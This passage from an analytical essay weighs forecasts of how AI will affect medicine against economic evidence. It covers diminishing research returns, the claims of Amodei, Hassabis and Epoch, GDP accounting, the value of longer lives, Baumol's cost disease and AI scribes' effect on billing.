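to life expectancy. Once mortality from the disease has halved, the next 10 percent fall adds only about half as much. People saved from one disease also remain exposed to all the others. Jones describes this as a second bottleneck, because a long and healthy life requires many organs to keep working, and progress against heart disease does little for a patient with dementia.

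Research productivity doesn't necessarily decline at every stage. For cancer, it rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a young field or a new tool may make discoveries easier for a while. This gives some support to Amodei's emphasis on tools.

Bloom and colleagues use an equation that shows how diminishing returns limit a burst of research:

growth rate = α · S / A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI permanently multiplies research effort by ten, technology grows ten times as fast at first. But with β at 3.4, their estimate for the whole American economy, doubling A multiplies A^β by about ten. Growth therefore returns to its old rate once technology reaches about twice the level it would otherwise have had.

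Nobody has a comparable estimate of β for medicine. Bloom and colleagues didn't make one because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade rather than by a steady percentage. For computer chips they found a β of only 0.2, so the same increase in effort would eventually raise the level of technology 100,000-fold. The β for medicine could fall anywhere in a very wide range. But for any β above zero, a forecaster who multiplies today's rate of progress by 2.25 and holds it there for fifty years will overestimate the gain.

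If AI kept getting more capable, it might produce more than a single burst, because in this equation faster growth in research effort permanently raises the growth rate. But if experiments are a strong bottleneck, more AI eventually adds almost nothing to effective effort, and laboratories and trials would have to keep expanding too.

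## What forecasts of AI-driven growth assume about medicine

Forecasts of AI's effect on medicine range from the end of most disease within ten years to hardly any change. Much of that range comes from disagreement about what limits health, but some forecasters are also predicting different outcomes. One predicts cures and another predicts growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and either can change a lot while the other barely changes.

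### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after someone builds what he calls powerful AI. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that such a system might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. If it takes one or two years, the 5 to 10 years would end between about 2032 and 2038.

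Amodei chose a factor of ten rather than a hundred because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one.

The forecast assumes that most of the remaining disease persists because of a knowledge bottleneck. Amodei expects delivery to be fairly easy, because new medicines generally reach patients once companies have developed them. That expectation is reasonable for a vaccine or a one-time cure, but much less so for a pill that people must take for life, as the poor control of high blood pressure shows.

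Some of his specific predictions also go further than the general one. He says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year and that reductions of 95 percent or more seem possible. At 2 percent a year, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100 years. A 95 percent reduction would take 148 years, so the cancer prediction requires AI to speed up the existing trend more than tenfold. The American rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, which is closer to 1.3 percent a year, and part of that decline came from less smoking.

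His prediction that lifespans could double, to about 150, is more radical still. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, so a complete cure would lower the risk at each age by about a fifth and postpone death by

8 × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 2.6 years.

By the same rule, raising life expectancy from 79 to 150 would require death rates at every age to fall nearly 500-fold. Curing diseases one at a time won't achieve that, so this prediction depends on slowing aging. Coey (2026) calculates that people whose risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old would live more than 1,000 years on average. Amodei's historical comparison, the near-doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century, is weak support for the prediction because much of that gain came from preventing the deaths of children. He acknowledges that another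 doubling would require different methods.

His recent public statements contain fewer conditions. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). A November video for investors in Anthropic's stock market listing showed him saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The 2024 essay had allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse.

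Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that timeline impossible. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that drug company executives objected that AI can't bypass development, trials and approval. Impossibility is hard to prove, but average development times support the critics. At the average pace of the 2010s, a drug that enters its first human trial now would win approval in 2037. For the prediction to come true, nearly all the necessary cures must either be in trials already or get through them much faster than usual. Amodei was also selling shares when he made the prediction, which is a reason to give more weight to the careful version in his essay.

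### Hassabis and Dourado on trials

Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic Labs, also emphasizes discovery. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that he believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory into computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient.

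He has acted on this belief. In August 2026 he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind, partly to spend more time at Isomorphic, as he and Pichai told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he expects a complete drug design engine within five to ten years but considers clinical trials and regulation the harder bottleneck. If the engine takes that long to build and its drugs then need years of testing, most of the cures would arrive after the decade he mentioned to CBS.

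In *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023), Dourado doubted that AI would transform the economy, because many of the largest industries, including health care, are held back by things other than a lack of intelligence. In medicine, he pointed to regulation and the cost of trials. His view is compatible with Hassabis's, since drug design could become 1,000 times more efficient while each drug still took ten years to arrive. They differ on whether the rules and methods for trials will change. Dourado wrote before AI could do much of a researcher's work, but better AI weakens his argument only if it also changes how regulators and companies test drugs.

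### Epoch's growth accounting

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, think both Amodei and Hassabis pay too much attention to research. They looked at where growth in American labor productivity (output per hour of work) came from between 1988 and 2022:

| Source | Percentage points of growth a year |
|---|---|
| Private research and development | about 0.2 |
| Public research | about 0.2 |
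| Other improvements, such as better management | about 0.4 |
| More equipment per worker, and other sources | about 1.1 |
| Total | about 1.9 |

Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of 1.9 points, or about 20 percent. They also estimate that a 1 percent increase in labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research. They conclude that AI will add more to growth by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing science, even when it can do both. The two later similarly argued that medicine needs a bigger economy more than it needs researchers.

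The gap between the effects of labor and research depends on which estimates are used. The paper acknowledges that the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply a research effect of about 0.3, which is half that of labor rather than a fifth. The paper also mostly treats a job as either automated or not, but scientists may get much more done with AI long before it can replace them.

A more basic problem for medicine is that the 20 percent is a share of measured output, which doesn't include the value of longer lives. William Nordhaus's *The Health of Nations* (2002) estimated that the longer lives Americans gained over the twentieth century were worth about as much to them as all the growth in their other consumption. Suppose research produced 20 percent of the growth in consumption and 35 percent of the gain in health, the share that Hall and Jones attribute to technology. Then for every $2 of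 total benefit, half from consumption and half from health, research contributed 20 cents through consumption and 35 cents through health. Epoch's accounts would omit the health portion, which is nearly two-thirds of research's benefit. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates for different periods, but it means Epoch could be right that broad automation will dominate GDP and still underestimate how much research will matter to people.

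### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists who study automation mostly expect slower growth than people at AI companies do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) argues that growth may be limited by what is essential but hard to improve, rather than by what we are good at.

Jones and Tonetti turned this idea into a simulation of the American economy. In their model, growth speeds up for at least fifty years as AI takes over more tasks, because automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth still reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If every industry instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. (No real economy could do that. It means the model has automated the last weak link.)

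Jones and Tonetti estimate that if Americans had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of later productivity growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did. By analogy, improving AI that already reads scans would do less for medicine than building AI that takes over work only people now do. The estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated in which year, a step they call heroic.

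Other forecasts are much lower or much higher. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that raises this to 0.7 points. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. Much of this disagreement is about when AI will be able to do most jobs, which has little to do with medicine.

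Surveys of AI researchers don't settle the timing. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For fully automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is just a collection of tasks, so this 69-year gap is a good reason to distrust both dates. A weaker reason is that AI has improved far more since 2023 than most people expected, so the dates are probably too late.

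### What GDP counts

The two bottlenecks enter the economic statistics in different ways. Suppose health care is 18 percent of GDP, AI can do tasks that make up 30 percent of its cost, and AI halves the cost of those tasks. The saving is

0.18 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.027,

or 2.7 percent of GDP. If the people and equipment no longer needed in health care produce something equally valuable elsewhere, GDP rises by about 2.7 percent. This happens once. Spread over ten years, it adds about 0.27 percentage points to annual growth, and then growth returns to its old rate, although the country stays richer. Even if AI did those tasks for free, GDP would rise by only a little over 5 percent.

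GDP can rise in this way without anyone's health improving. The same patients can get the same treatment while fewer people fill in forms. If hospitals instead used the freed staff to provide more marginal care, GDP would again rise by about 2.7 percent, because it includes the additional visits and scans whether or not they help anyone.

Now suppose researchers discover a cheap pill that gives everyone an additional 0.1 years of healthy life, or about five weeks. Economists put a price on this using the value of a life-year, the sum they assign to one additional year in good health, which they infer from what people pay to reduce risks. At $100,000 per life-year, the pill is worth

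0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000

to each person. For 340 million Americans, that is $3.4 trillion. But GDP includes only what people spend on the pill. If the additional weeks come after retirement, people produce nothing more in them, and GDP per person falls by about 0.1 percent because there are slightly more people. If the additional weeks come during working life, the workforce grows by about 0.25 percent and GDP by about 0.15 percent. In either case, the statistics miss nearly all of the benefit.

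### Real prices for longer lives

Official figures support the first assumption. According to the US government's health accounts, health spending in 2024 was $5.3 trillion, or 18.0 percent of GDP, and averaged $15,474 per person. This implies a GDP of about $86,000 per person, so a 2.7 percent gain would be worth about $2,300 per person every year.

There is no official figure for the share of health care that AI could do. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023), by Nikhil Sahni, David Cutler and colleagues, gives one of the more careful estimates. It estimates that wider use of the AI then available could save 5 to 10 percent of American health spending within five years, or 0.9 to 1.8 percent of GDP, compared with 2.7 percent in the example. AI has become much more capable since then, so 2.7 percent may no longer be a generous estimate of what is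 technically possible. But it is large compared with some forecasts for the whole economy. Coey describes economists' models in which AI makes total output only 4 percent higher by 2040.

The assumption of $100,000 per life-year is probably too low. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. The average American has about 40 years left to live, so simple division gives around $340,000 per life-year. At that price, the pill is worth $34,000 to each person.

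A large cut in the cost of care is worth more than a small medical advance, because the $2,300 saving recurs every year while the pill's benefit comes only once. Over 40 years, with future money discounted at 3 percent a year, cheaper care is worth about $54,000 per person. To match that, new cures would have to add about 0.54 life-years per person if each life-year is valued at $100,000, or 0.16 if it is valued at $340,000.

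Curing cancer would be worth more than either. If a cure adds the estimated 2.6 years of life, and those years arrive about 35 years from now on average, it is worth about $90,000 per person today at the lower price and $310,000 at the higher one. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used a much more detailed method in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) and got a result of similar size. They estimated that lowering cancer deaths by 1 percent would be worth nearly $500 billion to Americans, including those not yet born. That was about 5 percent of GDP in 2000, but almost none of this value would ever have appeared in GDP.

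They also compared past gains with their cost. Longer lives after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, and the growth in medical spending equaled only 36 percent of the total value. This is good evidence that the overall improvement in health was worth more than the added spending. It doesn't show that the spending caused the improvement, since people also smoked less, and we can learn little from it about the value of marginal care.

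### Baumol's cost disease

Even if AI does nothing for health care, it can make health care more expensive relative to everything else. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians could take factory jobs, so concert halls have to raise musicians' pay as factory wages rise. The cost of a concert goes up although the performance hasn't changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and nursing is prone to it because, like a concert, it depends heavily on people's time.

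Suppose 18 of every 100 workers are in health care, and AI doubles what everyone else can produce in an hour but does not change productivity in health care. If people want to keep consuming care and other things in the same proportions, about 30 of every 100 workers must now be in health care. Total output rises by 69 percent instead of doubling, and health care's share of spending grows from 18 to about 30 percent without any loss of efficiency.

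This is the weak-link argument applied to a single industry. It also means a rising health budget is poor evidence of waste, or of AI failing elsewhere. Coey draws a more optimistic explanation for the rising share from Hall and Jones's model. If AI makes many more years of life available, but expensive, people will want to spend much more of their income on them. Spending figures can't distinguish between these two explanations, which have very different implications for health.

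Scott Gottlieb, a physician who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has argued that AI could cure the cost disease in medicine if regulators let it do some tasks that only physicians now do. Software can save more by replacing doctors' tasks than by assisting with them. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, a 15-minute visit takes $50 of the doctor's time. A tool that saves two minutes per visit saves about $7. Software that could safely handle one visit in three without a doctor would save an average of about $17 per visit, and the saving would grow as doctors' wages rose.

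Gottlieb, who is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in health technology, has thinner evidence that AI is ready. In 2024 he and Shani Benezra gave five chatbots 50 questions from the American medical licensing exam, and the best answered 98 percent correctly. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, but a doctor has to diagnose a patient who may not mention the important symptom. A better test would be to let AI do one narrow task alone and count the mistakes. Utah started such a test in January 2026, when it allowed the start-up Doctronic to use AI to renew routine prescriptions.

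### Does AI lower the bill?

Cheaper work lowers total spending only if people don't respond by using much more care. In the example above, AI cuts the cost of care by 15 percent, so total spending would fall unless use rose by about 18 percent or more. RAND's researchers estimated that a 10 percent fall in price raises the use of care by about 2 percent. At that rate, a 15 percent fall would raise use by about 3 percent, and spending would drop by about 12 percent.

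That hopeful calculation assumes that lower costs lead to lower prices. In the United States, Medicare sets its fees by formula and private insurers negotiate theirs, so a clinic whose costs fall may keep the difference. Most clinics also earn more when they provide more services, so they have more reason to buy AI that finds additional work or justifies a higher fee than AI that makes a visit unnecessary.

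Early evidence about AI scribes fits this concern. Medicare pays roughly $90 for a simple return visit and $130 for a more complicated one, and the doctor's note has to support the higher fee. If fuller notes move one visit in ten into the higher category, the average fee rises by $4, though patients get the same care. *Ambient AI Scribes and the Coding Arms Race* (2025), a policy brief in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports that one health system in Virginia billed for 11 percent more physician work after adopting a scribe. The system's doctors also recorded 14 percent more of the diagnoses that raise payments to private Medicare plans.

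Those are before-and-after figures from a single organization, and some of the added diagnoses may be real illnesses that doctors used to leave out of their notes. A study of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, by A Jay Holmgren and colleagues is better evidence because it compared physicians who adopted a scribe with colleagues who had none. Those with a scribe billed about 6 percent more work a week but saw only about 3 percent more patients, so around half of the increase came from billing more per visit. Insurers are responding by using AI to review and reject claims, and both insurers and providers could spend more arguing over the same treatment.

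Higher billing can also inflate GDP. Statisticians usually track the price of each type of visit, so a shift from simple visits to complicated ones is counted as more medical care rather than higher prices. If health care output rose after clinics adopted AI, a forecaster might mistake the rise for a productivity gain even if only the visit notes had changed.

AI that finds more disease raises spending more directly. Yuichi Mori and colleagues (2023) pooled randomized trials in which software helped doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. With the software, the share of patients who needed frequent follow-up examinations under American guidelines rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI also found more cancers while reducing the work of reading the images. Each additional cancer leads to a biopsy and usually surgery, which cost far more than reading a mammogram,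 though the money is well spent if early treatment saves lives.

None of these studies measured what happened to total health spending. Their results make it seem more likely that AI will raise American spending at first, because clinics can change their billing within months, while handing doctors' tasks to software requires new rules. A hospital with a fixed annual budget gains nothing from billing more, so the same tools could save money in countries that pay hospitals that way.

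### Four numbers instead of one

A forecast that AI will "transform health care" could be about cheaper paperwork or a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It would be easier to check if forecasters gave separate numbers for four quantities:

| Quantity | What to predict | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Care costs | The change in the cost of a given treatment, and in total spending | $15,474 per American in 2024 |
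| Delivery of known treatments | The share of patients who get a treatment that works | About one in five people with high blood pressure have it under control |
| Rate of discovery | The number of effective new treatments a year | About 50 new drugs a year in the United States, many with small benefits |
| Testing time | Years from the first human trial to approval | 10.5 years on average in the 2010s |

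When a forecast states testing time separately, readers can see how much its result depends on the date it is for. Suppose AI makes discovery ten times faster from the start of 2028, and trials can handle all the additional drugs. If testing takes 10.5 years, none of these discoveries will have reached patients by the start of 2036. If it takes 4 years, patients will have the equivalent of 40 years of discoveries at the old rate, and if it takes 1 year, they will have 70. By the start of 2050, they will have 115 years of discoveries with the slowest testing and 210 with the fastest. Testing time therefore largely determines a ten-year forecast like Amodei's, but changes a forecast for 2050 by less than a factor of two.

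Delivery determines how much of this benefit reaches patients. If a new pill could prevent every heart attack but reached only one in five of the people who needed it, four-fifths of the heart attacks would still happen. Reaching three in five would prevent three times as many heart attacks, without another discovery or trial.
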